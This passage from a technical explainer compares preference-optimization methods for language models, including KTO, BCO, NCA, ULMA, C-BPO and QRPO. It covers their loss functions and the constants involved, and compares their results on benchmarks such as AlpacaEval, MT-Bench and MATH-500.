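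The researchers also removed up to 90% of the good examples before training Llama-7B, leaving as few as one good response for every ten bad ones. With λ_D raised to 13.33, KTO still outperformed DPO. This shows that KTO doesn't depend on having both responses from each pair. However, DPO was easy to beat at this size, because none of the methods improved much on supervised fine-tuning for models with up to 7 billion parameters.

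### Does the psychology explain the results?

The last three rows of the table show results with parts of the loss changed. Removing the reference point z₀ lowered scores by a few points but left KTO well ahead of DPO on GSM8K and BBH, so z₀ can't account for most of the advantage. The shape of the value function mattered more. Replacing 1 − σ with −log σ, the function in DPO's loss, brought all four results close to DPO's. With −log σ, a badly misjudged example keeps nearly its full influence on training, while under KTO that influence fades. KTO's advantage in this test therefore seems to come largely from its loss flattening out for such examples. With a straight line as the value function, the loss never flattens, which probably explains the collapse on BBH.

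Ethayarajh and colleagues can count this in favour of prospect theory, since flattening is part of the theory. But any bounded loss limits the influence of extreme examples, whether or not it resembles human psychology, and UltraFeedback's labels are noisy enough for that limit to help.

Imitating human loss aversion by weighting bad responses more heavily than good ones gave worse results. Setting λ_D = 0.5 and λ_U = 1 makes bad responses count twice as much, close to the human figure of 2.25. Compared with equal weights, this lowered scores from 52.6 to 30.5 on BBH and from 53.5 to 47.0 on GSM8K. The paper generally recommends weighting good responses at least as heavily as bad ones.

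Ethayarajh and colleagues make a broader claim about what they call human-aware losses, or HALOs. A loss belongs to this family if, apart from a constant, it is an average of

a · v(r(y) − average of r over a reference distribution)

where r is the log-ratio multiplied by a chosen factor, v never decreases, and a is a nonzero coefficient. DPO qualifies with the rejected response as its reference point, and so does the clipped loss in PPO. In the Pythia and Llama tests, these two did at least as well as two methods outside the family, though the differences were significant only from 13 billion parameters up. PPO, run on fixed data with rewards of just +1 and −1, matched DPO on every model except the largest Llama, which encouraged the researchers to try binary labels.

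The definition of a human-aware loss is too broad to explain why a method works. Even the version of KTO that collapsed on BBH meets it, because its value function is a straight line that never decreases.

### Class weights and other settings

When good and bad examples are unequal in number, the paper recommends choosing the weights so that

(λ_D · number of good examples) / (λ_U · number of bad examples) is between 1 and 1.5

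With one good example for every ten bad ones and λ_U = 1, λ_D should be between 10 and 15. The value of 13.33 above gives a ratio of 4 to 3, which worked best on the mix of three datasets. On UltraFeedback, a ratio of 1 to 1 worked best. For tasks such as preventing toxic output, where avoiding bad responses matters more, the researchers suggest a ratio below 1.

The weights also change what counts as a good response. If a share p of the labels on some response are good, KTO raises its score when

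p · λ_D > (1 − p) · λ_U

With equal weights, the response needs a majority of good labels, but with λ_D = 10 and λ_U = 1 it needs only 9%. The unequal weights make sense if the good examples went missing by accident, as in the experiment, but they set a very low standard if users dislike most of what they see.

| Setting | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| Learning rate | 5 × 10⁻⁶ with the AdamW optimiser for models of about 8 billion parameters |
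| β | 0.1 by default |
| β, if the model has already trained on the same data | 0.01 to 0.1 |
| β, if the starting model is already strong | 0.1 to 0.5 |
| Batch size | 8 to 128, with at least 2 per microbatch |

The learning rate matters most. KTO usually needs 2 to 10 times DPO's rate, and the recommended value is 5 × 10⁻⁶, which is 10 times DPO's default. If the scores of good and bad responses both fall, the rate may be too high. The paper's comparisons mostly used DPO's default rate for every method, so they may understate KTO's performance.

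### Later comparisons

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, compared KTO with DPO and their own method on pairs built from UltraFeedback prompts. These are the results for two 7-billion-parameter Mistral models, one with only supervised fine-tuning on open data and one that its developer had already trained to follow instructions:

| | AlpacaEval 2, fine-tuned | Arena-Hard, fine-tuned | AlpacaEval 2, instruct | Arena-Hard, instruct |
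|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 8.4 | 1.3 | 17.1 | 12.6 |
| KTO | 13.1 | 5.6 | 24.5 | 17.9 |
| DPO | 15.1 | 10.4 | 26.8 | 16.3 |
| SimPO | 21.5 | 16.6 | 32.1 | 21.0 |

The AlpacaEval figures are length-controlled. KTO scores below DPO in three of the four columns and below SimPO in all four. Matrenok and colleagues cite this study as their other reason for leaving KTO out.

Meng and colleagues' results also conflict with those in the KTO paper. Both teams started from a Mistral model fine-tuned on the same kind of chat data, trained it on UltraFeedback, and reported AlpacaEval 2 win rates without length control. The starting models scored similarly, at 6.2% and 6.4%. Meng and colleagues got 12.5% with DPO and 9.1% with KTO, while Ethayarajh and colleagues got 7.8% with DPO and 12.5% with KTO. Different training settings are a likely cause, since Meng and colleagues stress that all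 these methods, including DPO, need careful tuning.

Ethayarajh and colleagues write that "there is no one HALO that is universally superior." They recommend KTO when labels are binary, especially when good and bad examples are unequal in number. They expect DPO to do better when the data consists of comparisons with little noise and few contradictions.

*Humanline*, by two of KTO's creators and Liu, agrees with that expectation. It brings back the part of prospect theory that KTO left out, the distortion of probabilities. In practice, the method repeatedly copies the trained model's previous weights into the reference model, and limits each token's probability ratio to between 0.22 and 4.48 before computing the loss. Liu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on chat data and measured length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

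| | KTO | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed dataset | 17.4% | 18.1% |
| Fixed dataset, with the changes | 22.2% | 24.8% |
| Fresh responses from the model | 22.5% | 25.0% |
| Fresh responses, with the changes | 22.8% | 26.8% |

With the changes, training on a fixed dataset worked about as well as training on fresh responses, but KTO gained less than DPO. Without length control, KTO's win rate on the fixed dataset rose only from 14.1% to 14.7%. Its labels again came from splitting pairs. Liu and colleagues report that, for the fresh responses, splitting pairs worked better than labeling responses good or bad by reward thresholds.

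Most of the improvement came from updating the reference model, which can be explained without psychology. After an update, the score measures only how far the model has moved recently, so the reference no longer holds the model near its starting point. The changes also helped GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, on mathematics problems, where people's perception of probability should hardly matter. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that prospect theory may not apply to generated text.

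KTO looks stronger in mathematics. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Step-KTO*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in three rounds. In each round the model wrote eight solutions per problem, and a program marked the final answers. The pairwise baseline, IRPO, adds a supervised fine-tuning term to DPO. These are the accuracies on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, from a starting point of 53.4%:

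| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRPO | 58.2% | 57.2% | 55.4% |
| KTO | 56.2% | 59.4% | 60.6% |
| Step-KTO | 59.4% | 63.6% | 63.2% |

IRPO led KTO after one round and then declined, while KTO kept improving. Step-KTO adds a good or bad label for every step of a solution. A 70-billion-parameter model that can see the reference solution assigns these labels. Each step has its own log-ratio and its own KL reference point, and the step losses are added to the ordinary KTO loss. Step-KTO reduced the share of correct answers with a flawed step in the solution from 27.3% to 19.9%. Ordinary KTO reduced it to 21.1%, so most of the improvement didn't require step labels.

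In *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization*, Jindal, Sang and colleagues (2025) change the reference point for diffusion language models, which refine a whole text in parallel. The exact probability of a response is impractical to compute in these models, so the researchers estimate it from random samples. They replace the mismatched pairs with the average score of the actual responses in the batch, which needs no extra pass. They prove that, among reference points shared by a whole batch, this average adds the least sampling noise. An automatic judge gave their 8-billion-parameter model win rates of 65.9% and 62.3% against its starting version on two datasets. The proof covers only noise and does not show that the average can stand in for V(x). The average also depends on the mix of labels. In a batch of only good responses, at least one must score at or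 below the reference point.

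## Treating the score as a classifier's output

KTO uses the logistic function σ for its shape, but σ is better known as the last step of a binary classifier. The classifier produces a number called a logit, and σ(logit) is the predicted probability of a positive label, so a logit of 0 means 50% and a logit of 2.2 means 90%. Several methods use the reference-relative score, sometimes shifted by a constant, as the logit of a classifier that predicts a response's label. Training this classifier also trains the language model, because the score is computed from the model's probabilities.

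### Point-wise DPO and ULMA

An early version of the idea is point-wise DPO, which Cai, Song and colleagues (2023), in *ULMA*, introduced for data with one label per response. They assume that a response with reward r(x,y) gets a good label with probability σ(r(x,y)). The reward equals the score plus V(x), so the cross-entropy loss is

good response: −log σ(score + V(x))

bad response: −log [1 − σ(score + V(x))]

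For numerical labels they use a squared error instead:

[label − V(x) − score]²

Apart from a factor of ½, this is the loss that DRO later used. DRO learns V(x), whereas Cai and colleagues set Z(x) to 1, which makes V(x) zero. They justify this by approximating exp(r/β) as 1 + r/β, which averages 1 if the rewards average zero. The approximation is only accurate when r/β is small, but they usually set β to 0.1. At that β, if half of the reference model's responses have a reward of 1 and half have −1, the average reward is zero, but Z is about 11,000 and V is 0.93. They also tried fixed values of log Z from −1 to 1 and found little difference, but at β = 0.1 that range changes V by at most 0.1 in either direction.

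With V set to zero, one training step moves the parameters in these directions:

good response: β · [1 − σ(score)] · ∇ log π_θ(y|x)

bad response: −β · σ(score) · ∇ log π_θ(y|x)

Both are supervised fine-tuning steps with a variable weight, but the second has its sign reversed. Cai and colleagues therefore proposed a hybrid, Unified Language Model Alignment (ULMA), which applies ordinary supervised fine-tuning to good responses and the classifier loss to bad ones. They reason that good examples are often worth copying closely, while lowering the probability of bad ones without limit harms the model.

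They tested these methods on a 7-billion-parameter Vicuna model. HH is a set of human comparisons from Anthropic, split into individually labeled responses, and Golden HH replaces its preferred responses with GPT-4's. QA-feedback contains wrong answers and human corrections. The red-team data have one conversation per prompt, rated from 0 to 4 for how successful an attempt to provoke harmful output was. The table shows how often GPT-4 judged the model's output at least as good as the dataset's response. GPT-4 judged helpfulness for QA-feedback and harmlessness for the other datasets.

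| | HH | Golden HH | QA-feedback | Red-team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on good responses | 86% | 97% | 66% | – |
| DPO | 84% | 95% | 76% | cannot run |
| Point-wise DPO | 87% | 96% | 75% | 90% |
| ULMA | 91% | 99% | 79% | 92% |

The margins of error are 2 to 4 points, so point-wise DPO and DPO are about equal. Supervised fine-tuning matches both on the two HH datasets, which suggests that the classifier loss added little there. The classifier loss added about 9 points on QA-feedback.

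### Binary Classifier Optimization

Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, connect the classifier to DPO. Take one good and one bad response to the same prompt, and write a = score(y_w) and b = −score(y_l). The DPO loss is

−log σ(a + b) = log(1 + e^−(a+b))

and the cross-entropy loss for the two responses, with a V of zero, is

−log σ(a) − log σ(b) = log[(1 + e^−a)(1 + e^−b)] = log(1 + e^−a + e^−b + e^−(a+b))

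The second expression contains every term in the first plus e^−a and e^−b, which are always positive. Cross-entropy is therefore always larger than the DPO loss, and reducing it lowers an upper bound on the DPO loss.

The extra terms depend on the level of the scores as well as the gap between them. The target scores of +0.366 and −0.634 from the earlier example have a DPO loss of 0.31 and a cross-entropy of 0.95. Scores of −2 and −3 have the same gap, and so the same DPO loss, but their cross-entropy is 2.18.

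Subtracting a number δ from both scores leaves the DPO loss unchanged, so the bound still holds for any δ. The extra terms become

e^−(score(y_w) − δ) + e^(score(y_l) − δ)

Their product is e^(score(y_l) − score(y_w)), which doesn't involve δ. Two positive numbers with a fixed product have the smallest sum when they are equal, and here that requires

δ = [score(y_w) + score(y_l)] / 2

A log of single responses has no pairs from which to compute this midpoint. Binary Classifier Optimization (BCO) therefore averages the scores of all good responses, does the same for all bad ones, and takes the midpoint of the two averages. It smooths this value over training with a moving average. The loss is

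average over good responses of −log σ(score − δ) + average over bad responses of −log σ(δ − score)

The shift tightens the bound, but it also removes most of the information about how high or low the scores are overall. When δ is the midpoint of each pair, scores of −2 and −3 give a cross-entropy of 0.95, the same as scores of +0.366 and −0.634. If every score in the dataset falls by 1, δ also falls by 1, and the loss returns to its old value.

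Like KTO's reference point, δ is one number for all prompts, but δ can be negative. In the two-prompt example, a log with equal numbers of good and bad responses to each prompt gives δ = −0.295 when the scores are at their targets. Good responses to both prompts then score above δ and bad ones below it, whereas the easy prompt's good responses scored below KTO's reference point.

Jung and colleagues argue that KTO is limited by not allowing its reference point to be negative. The average score over the reference model's responses is −β · KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ), so it must fall as the model moves away from the reference model. In one of their KTO runs, the reference point soon dropped to zero and stayed there. They think this ties the average score to zero and keeps the model close to the reference model.

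BCO's −log σ also keeps badly misclassified examples at nearly full weight, whereas KTO's loss lets their influence fade. This means BCO keeps learning from hard examples, but also from wrong labels. Using −log σ in KTO's loss lowered its GSM8K score in tests by Ethayarajh and colleagues, so −log σ isn't better in every setting.

### Good and bad labels from different prompts

The proof assumes that both responses answer the same prompt. Suppose instead that 80% of the thumbs-up in a log come from writing prompts and 80% of the thumbs-down come from coding prompts. The classifier can then reduce its loss by raising the scores of all logged writing responses and lowering those of all logged coding responses, without learning which answers are better. The inequality still holds, but the DPO loss it bounds now compares responses to different prompts, so the prompts' constants don't cancel.

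The first version of BCO, from April 2024, corrected for this by reweighting the thumbs-down records. It trained a separate classifier to estimate the probability p that a record has a thumbs-up from the prompt alone, and multiplied the loss of each thumbs-down by p/(1 − p). With equal numbers of both labels, a thumbs-down on a writing prompt gets a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4 and one on a coding prompt gets 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. The weighted thumbs-down are then 80% writing and 20% coding, like the thumbs-up.

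The reweighting reduces the influence of the coding failures, which make up most of the negative feedback, by three quarters. It also counts each of the few writing failures four times, which amplifies any mistakes in their labels. The version Jung and colleagues published in 2025 leaves the reweighting out.

### Experiments with BCO

The published tests use Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. GPT-4o compared each model's answers with the preferred answers in two preference datasets, UltraFeedback and Capybara. Cross-entropy without the shift always beat supervised fine-tuning but did worse than DPO. With the shift, it roughly matched DPO in most cases. KTO usually fell between supervised fine-tuning and DPO.

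These results probably understate KTO's performance. All methods used the same learning rate, 5 × 10⁻⁷, which is a tenth of what KTO's creators recommend. A low rate would also help explain why the KTO models stayed close to the reference. Jung and colleagues note that performance rose roughly with answer length, but they didn't adjust the win rates for it. For a 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained on UltraFeedback, answers averaged 283 tokens with plain cross-entropy, 298 with KTO, 326 with DPO and 333 with BCO.

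Another test used the helpfulness ratings in HelpSteer2. Responses with the top rating were labeled thumbs-up and all others thumbs-down, while DPO received the same responses as 7,221 pairs. BCO beat DPO on all four models, and KTO beat it only on the two smaller ones. The test left out pairs with equal ratings, so no pair had two thumbs-up responses. Since 38.65% of the responses were thumbs-up, about 23% of the pairs had two thumbs-down responses. For those pairs, BCO's labels showed that both responses were below the top rating, which DPO's preference pairs did not record.

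Jung and colleagues also trained two instruction-tuned models on HelpSteer2 and tested them on standard chat benchmarks. The comparison includes NCA, which is discussed in the next part. The AlpacaEval figures are length-controlled.

| | Llama 8B: MT-Bench | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard | Qwen 7B: MT-Bench | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 8.28 | 20.9 | 26.9 | 8.43 | 31.4 | 47.7 |
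| DPO | 8.17 | 26.0 | 29.5 | 8.40 | 31.0 | 47.8 |
| KTO | 8.24 | 23.4 | 27.8 | 8.30 | 28.3 | 47.8 |
| NCA | 8.32 | 25.6 | 29.6 | 8.45 | 30.2 | 49.0 |
| BCO | 8.32 | 28.6 | 31.4 | 8.59 | 30.5 | 50.6 |

BCO is best or tied for best in five columns. But the Arena-Hard scores have margins of 2 to 3 points, and for Qwen none of these methods improved on the starting model's AlpacaEval score. Jung and colleagues name the lack of any data from real thumbs-up clicks as their main limitation.

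### Noise Contrastive Alignment

BCO's classifier predicts a label. Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards*, set a different task, which is to guess which model wrote a response. Suppose a coin flip decides whether y comes from the best model π* or from the reference model. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it came from π* is

π*(y|x) / [π*(y|x) + π_ref(y|x)] = σ(log[π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)])

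The trained model stands in for π*, so the classifier's logit is the log-ratio ℓ = log[π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)], which is the score divided by β. The cross-entropy loss is

−(average over π* of log σ(ℓ)) − (average over π_ref of log σ(−ℓ))

Nobody can sample from π* before training has produced it. But π* is the reference model's distribution multiplied by w = exp(r(x,y)/β)/Z(x), so an average over π* equals a weighted average over the reference model's responses. The loss becomes

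−average over π_ref of [w · log σ(ℓ) + log σ(−ℓ)]

The first term pushes the response's probability up and the second pushes it down. They balance when w · σ(−ℓ) = σ(ℓ), which means e^ℓ = w, or

ℓ = r(x,y)/β − log Z(x)

Multiplying by β gives a score of r(x,y) − V(x), which is the target from the KL-penalised objective. Noise Contrastive Alignment (NCA) therefore has a value at which each response's score should stop changing, unlike KTO and BCO.

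The weight w contains Z(x), which NCA estimates by averaging exp(r/β) over K responses to the same prompt. For response i the loss is then

−[exp(r_i/β) / sum over j of exp(r_j/β)] · log σ(ℓ_i) − (1/K) · log σ(−ℓ_i)

For the hard prompt with β = 0.5, a sample of two good and three bad responses gives each good response a weight of 0.416 and each bad response a weight of 0.056. Dividing these by 1/K = 0.2 gives 2.08 and 0.28, the correct factors for the change in probability. If the sample has one good and three bad responses instead, Z is 2.60 rather than 3.56, and the good response's factor is 2.84. Multiplying the probability of every good response by that factor would bring their total to 1.14. With K = 1, the response's weight and 1/K are both always 1, so the model can't learn anything from logged data with one response per prompt using NCA.

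Chen and colleagues also derive a sister method, InfoNCA, from a task with several candidates. One of K responses comes from π* and the others from the reference model, and the classifier has to find the odd one out. The correct probability for response i is exp(r_i/β) divided by the sum of these terms, so the loss is

−sum over i of [exp(r_i/β) / sum over j of exp(r_j/β)] · log[exp(ℓ_i) / sum over j of exp(ℓ_j)]

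Adding a constant to every ℓ doesn't change the loss, so InfoNCA adjusts only the differences in ℓ between responses. With two responses and β close to zero, the first fraction becomes 1 for the better response and 0 for the other, which leaves the DPO loss, −log σ(ℓ_w − ℓ_l).

Under the same conditions NCA becomes

−log σ(ℓ_w) − ½ · log σ(−ℓ_w) − ½ · log σ(−ℓ_l)

The preferred response now has its own target, ℓ_w = log 2, and training raises the response's probability whenever it is less than twice its starting value. DPO sets no such target, and in Chen and colleagues' runs the probability of preferred responses rose under NCA and fell under DPO.

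Unlike the derivation, the code multiplies the log-ratio by a second coefficient, usually 0.01 or 0.1, before using it as the logit. With any coefficient below 1, the target probabilities add up to more than 1 unless the target log-ratios are all zero. On the hard prompt, a coefficient of 0.5 would require each good response to become 4.3 times as likely, for a total probability of 1.73. The proof that NCA reaches the best model therefore doesn't cover the settings used in the experiments.

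### Results for NCA and InfoNCA

The chat experiments used a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 rated four responses to each of about 64,000 prompts. The standard DPO run paired the highest-rated response with one of the other three, chosen at random. Two variants used all four responses.

| | MT-bench | AlpacaEval | Human preference over standard DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
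| Starting model | 6.45 | 85.2% | – |
| KTO | 7.12 | 91.9% | – |
| DPO | 7.34 | 90.6% | – |
| DPO, best against each other response | 7.22 | 91.6% | 58.1% |
| DPO, all six pairs | 7.38 | 90.3% | 48.1% |
| InfoNCA | 7.63 | 92.4% | 56.9% |
| NCA | 7.52 | 90.3% | 59.4% |

InfoNCA did best on both automatic benchmarks, MT-bench and AlpacaEval. NCA did better than DPO on MT-bench and with human judges, but not on AlpacaEval. One of the DPO variants did almost as well with human judges, so some of the gain seems to come from using more responses. Going from two to four responses per prompt raised the average benchmark result of InfoNCA and NCA from 81.9 to 83.5, with MT-bench rescaled to 100.

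InfoNCA and NCA both depended on the reference model. When Chen and colleagues removed it by replacing the log-ratio with the raw log-probability, MT-bench scores fell to 4.65 for InfoNCA and 5.82 for NCA, both below the starting model's score. Adding a supervised fine-tuning term recovered most of the drop.

For maths and coding they trained on UltraInteract, a set of comparisons between solutions to reasoning problems. These are averages over eight benchmarks:

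| | Mistral 7B | Mixtral 8×7B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 24.5 | 56.3 |
| DPO | 25.5 | 50.1 |
| NCA | 35.7 | 57.9 |

Nearly all of NCA's 10-point lead on the smaller model came from three sets of school-level word problems. On one of them, SVAMP, NCA scored 65.3 and DPO 34.1. DPO did better on HumanEval, a programming test, where it scored 31.7 and NCA 26.8. On the larger model, NCA improved little on the starting model, and most of its lead came from DPO lowering the score. Chen and colleagues suggest that copying the preferred response closely matters more when it is a correct solution than when it is only the better of two chat answers.

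### When every response is approved

A label classifier goes wrong when, for example, users approve every response to a prompt 90% of the time. No response is better than another, so the best model is the reference model and every score should be zero. But a classifier trained on these labels would fit a logit of log 9 ≈ 2.2 to every response, because σ(2.2) ≈ 0.9. At β = 0.5, a score of 2.2 makes a response 81 times as likely as under the reference model. If every response had that score, the probabilities would sum to 81 instead of 1.

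Under the assumption behind point-wise DPO, the reward here is 2.2 for every response, so V(x) is 2.2 and the correct score is zero. Setting V to zero causes the problem. At the start of training, the good labels raise the log-probability of the logged responses with a weight of 0.9 · 0.5, and the bad labels lower it with a weight of 0.1 · 0.5. Apart from the factor β, the net effect is 0.4 of a supervised step towards the logged responses.

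These steps average out to zero if the current model wrote the responses. If the log contained every response in the reference model's proportions, the constraint would hold all the scores at zero. But when the log is small and comes from another system, the model learns to imitate that system, even though the labels don't justify it. The imitation is stronger with ULMA because it copies every approved response at full weight.

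Other methods avoid the error to different degrees:

| Method | What happens on the prompt with 90% approval |
|---|---|
| DPO and other pairwise losses | Each response is equally likely to win, so the target gap is zero |
| NCA | Equal rewards give equal weights, so each target is zero |
| DRO | V rises to 0.9, and residuals of +0.1 and −0.9 cancel on average |
| BCO and KTO, with good and bad labels balanced | The pushes cancel if all prompts have the same approval rate |
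| BCO with reweighting by prompt | The pushes cancel on each prompt, if the prompt classifier is accurate |

The condition on BCO and KTO is serious. Suppose half of the prompts have an approval rate of 90% and the other half 50%, again with no differences between responses to the same prompt. After balancing the labels, the logit that minimizes BCO's classifier loss is still +1.35 for every response to the first group and −0.85 for every response to the second. A single δ can't bring both to zero.

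Reweighting the labels can correct for differences in approval rate between prompts. If one group of prompts has 90% approval and another has 50%, a thumbs-down counts nine times in the first group and once in the second, so good and bad labels have equal total weight on every prompt. This subtracts each prompt's log-odds of approval from the logit, much as DRO's value network subtracts V(x). BCO therefore dropped the part of the method that came closest to supplying a constant for each prompt. Reweighting doesn't recover V(x) in general, though. When labels are certain, the loss still pushes the logits toward infinity.

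### One user's texts against everyone else's

*Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies the BCO loss to data without explicit user ratings. To train a model to write like a particular user, the method treats that user's past texts as good responses and other users' texts as bad ones.

Other people's texts are mostly competent writing, so pushing them down also suppresses what all the users have in common, such as knowing how to write a headline. The labels also come from different prompts for each user, so the classifier can separate them partly by subject. To correct for the overlap, the method, C-BPO, borrows from positive-unlabelled learning, which trains classifiers on positive examples and an unlabelled mixture. It assumes that a share q of the other users' data would suit the target user, and subtracts that share from the penalty. With u = score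 − δ, the loss is

average over the user's texts of −log σ(u) + [1/(1 − q)] · max(0, N)

N = average over others' texts of −log σ(−u) − q · (average over the user's texts of −log σ(−u))

To estimate q, Ma and colleagues train a small classifier to recognise the user's texts. They divide its average output on other people's texts by its average output on the user's texts that were left out of its training. If these averages are 0.32 and 0.8, q is 0.4.

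The correction also strengthens the push towards the user's own texts. At q = 0.5, while N is positive, the terms for those texts add up to −u, so the push no longer fades as the score rises. This part of the loss is then ordinary supervised fine-tuning multiplied by β. ULMA uses the same term without the β.

The tests used a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and measured word overlap (ROUGE-1) between its output and what each user wrote. CoPE, one of the baselines, uses DPO with texts that the model generated as the rejected responses.

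| | Abstracts | Reviews | Forum posts | Headlines | Paper titles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on the user's texts | 0.378 | 0.319 | 0.278 | 0.203 | 0.510 |
| KTO | 0.370 | 0.298 | 0.269 | 0.191 | 0.491 |
| BCO | 0.373 | 0.315 | 0.272 | 0.197 | 0.507 |
| CoPE | 0.392 | 0.335 | 0.281 | 0.205 | 0.519 |
| C-BPO | 0.398 | 0.353 | 0.291 | 0.215 | 0.539 |

Plain KTO and BCO did worse than supervised fine-tuning on all five tasks, so the uncorrected negative labels hurt performance. They did even worse when the other users resembled the target user, which fits the explanation that they penalize habits the users share. C-BPO gained most when the other users were very different from the target user.

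Word overlap rewards imitation of the user's past writing, but a user might prefer something better than they would have written. The method also needs the raw texts of other users. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that this is a privacy risk and rules out some deployments, such as training on a user's own device.

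## Turning rewards into ranks so that the constant is known

DRO trains a network to learn V(x), while KTO and BCO share one value across prompts. A shared value would be correct if V(x) were the same for every prompt. Quantile Reward Policy Optimization (QRPO), the method of Matrenok and colleagues, replaces each reward with the response's rank among the reference model's responses to that prompt. This makes V(x) the same for every prompt, because it then depends only on β.

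### Why sampling does not reveal the constant

Z(x) is a sum over every possible text, which is infeasible to compute directly. Each response contributes to the sum only through its probability and its reward, so Z(x) depends only on how the reference model's rewards are distributed on that prompt. The obvious way to estimate it is the average that NCA uses, taken over a sample of scored responses.

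This average can be far off because the exponential gives rare high rewards enormous weight. Suppose the rewards on a prompt are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and β = 0.1. A response with a reward of 3 then counts about 10¹³ times as much as one with a reward of 0. Half of Z comes from responses more than 10 standard deviations above the mean, which occur about once in 10²³ samples. The true V is 5, but an estimate from ten samples would typically be about 1.3. The error of 3.7 would shift every target log-probability by 37 nats.

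With n samples and a reward standard deviation of σ, the standard deviation of the estimated V is roughly

β · √[(exp(σ²/β²) − 1)/n]

once n is well above exp(σ²/β²). Matrenok and colleagues conclude that σ = 1 and β = 0.1 would require about 10⁴⁰ samples per prompt. (The exact value of e¹⁰⁰ is nearer 10⁴³, which is no less hopeless.) The difficulty depends on the ratio of σ to β. If σ is only twice β, exp(σ²/β²) is 55, and if it is five times β, the figure is 7 × 10¹⁰.

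### The constant for ranks

QRPO avoids the problem by choosing a reward whose distribution is known in advance. The rank of a response is

q(x,y) = the share of the reference model's responses to x whose reward is no higher than r(x,y)

A rank of 0.9 means that the response equals or beats 90% of what the reference model would write. If the rewards are continuous, so that ties don't occur, 10% of the reference model's responses have ranks below 0.1, another 10% have ranks between 0.1 and 0.2, and so on. The ranks spread evenly between 0 and 1 on every prompt, whatever the original rewards look like. The average of exp(q/β) is then a simple integral:

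Z = ∫₀¹ exp(t/β) dt = β · (exp(1/β) − 1)

For β = 0.1, Z is 2,203 and V = 0.1 · log 2,203 = 0.770. Each target score is the rank minus 0.770:

| Rank | Target score | Factor applied to the response's probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.230 | 10 |
| 0.9 | +0.130 | 3.7 |
| 0.77 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | −0.270 | 1/15 |
| 0 | −0.770 | 1/2,200 |

Only responses above roughly the 77th percentile should become more likely. Their combined probability rises from 23% under the reference model to 90% under the best model. A lower β raises this threshold, to the 95.4th percentile at β = 0.01 and the 99.3rd at β = 0.001.

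This explains why training with DPO can make the preferred responses less likely along with the rejected ones, which puzzles people who use it. Matrenok and colleagues trained on a preference dataset in which the preferred responses had an average rank of about 0.91 and the rejected ones about 0.45. With β = 0.1, the preferred responses became more likely and the rejected ones less likely. With β at 0.01 or below, both became less likely, as expected when the break-even rank is above 0.91.

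Ranks also remove the prompt shifts described earlier. A judge who marks all medical answers harshly marks the reference model's medical answers just as harshly, so the ranks don't change. Every rank lies between 0 and 1, so a given β means the same thing whether the rewards are a reward model's scores or the share of tests passed.

### The link to best-of-N sampling

Best-of-N sampling draws N responses from the reference model and keeps the one with the highest reward. A response of rank t is kept if the other N − 1 all rank lower, which has probability t^(N−1). Since any of the N draws could be the one kept, best-of-N sampling makes the response N · t^(N−1) times as likely as under the reference model.

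If the reward were log t instead of t, the best model for the KL-penalised objective would have exactly the best-of-N distribution, with N = 1/β + 1. Near the top rank, log t is close to t − 1, so QRPO's best model resembles best-of-N sampling there. At β = 0.1, N is 11. Best-of-11 sampling makes a top-ranked response 11 times as likely as under the reference model, and QRPO makes it 10 times as likely. At rank 0.9, the factors are 3.8 and 3.7. The two methods differ more at lower ranks. A median response becomes 93 times less likely under best-of-11 and 15 times less likely under QRPO.

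Matrenok and colleagues prove that the two optimal models converge as β shrinks. In preliminary tests, training on log t still gave slightly worse results than training on t. They attribute such differences to how training proceeds, since a real network doesn't reach the optimum.

### The algorithm

Most of the extra work happens before training starts. For every prompt in the dataset, the reference model writes n responses and the reward function scores them. QRPO samples these reference responses at temperature 1, without cutting off unlikely tokens, to preserve the model's natural variety. In early experiments, less varied samples led to worse results. The reward function also scores the training responses, and the reference model computes their log-probabilities.

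Training then minimises the same squared error as DRO, but replaces the reward with the rank and the learned V with the known constant. QRPO estimates the rank from the n reference rewards. Suppose a 100-token program passes 70% of its tests, and 17 of 20 reference programs pass 70% or fewer. Its rank is 0.85, so with β = 0.1 its target score is 0.080. Training should raise its log-probability by 0.80 nats, from −69.3 to −68.5, and no further.

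The training responses can come from any source, including the reference responses. However, QRPO needs a way to score new responses from the reference model, such as a reward model or a set of tests. A log of thumbs-up clicks isn't enough, because no user has rated those responses. A developer with only such a log would first have to train a reward model on it.

### Results on chat and code

Matrenok and colleagues compared QRPO with DPO, REBEL and SimPO and trained 225 models with each method. The chat tests used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and two datasets, UltraFeedback and Magpie-Air. The responses in Magpie-Air come from a Llama model stronger than either starting model. For each model and dataset, the researchers tried nine combinations of learning rate and β with six ways of preparing the model and its training responses. They then selected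 the best checkpoint on validation prompts. These are the length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

| | Llama, Magpie-Air | Llama, UltraFeedback | Mistral, Magpie-Air | Mistral, UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 18.1% | 18.1% | 27.6% | 27.2% |
| DPO | 47.7% | 39.4% | 42.1% | 38.8% |
| REBEL | 46.3% | 39.5% | 40.7% | 31.5% |
| SimPO | 49.2% | 47.0% | 44.0% | 38.8% |
| QRPO | 50.6% | 49.8% | 44.4% | 38.8% |

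QRPO leads on Llama but is level with SimPO on Mistral. Without length control, DPO beat QRPO on Mistral with both datasets (49.8% to 46.6% and 39.0% to 36.7%), but each figure has a margin of error of nearly 2 points, so those gaps are uncertain. In two of the six set-ups for Mistral on UltraFeedback, no QRPO checkpoint beat the model it started from, while DPO improved on the starting model in both.

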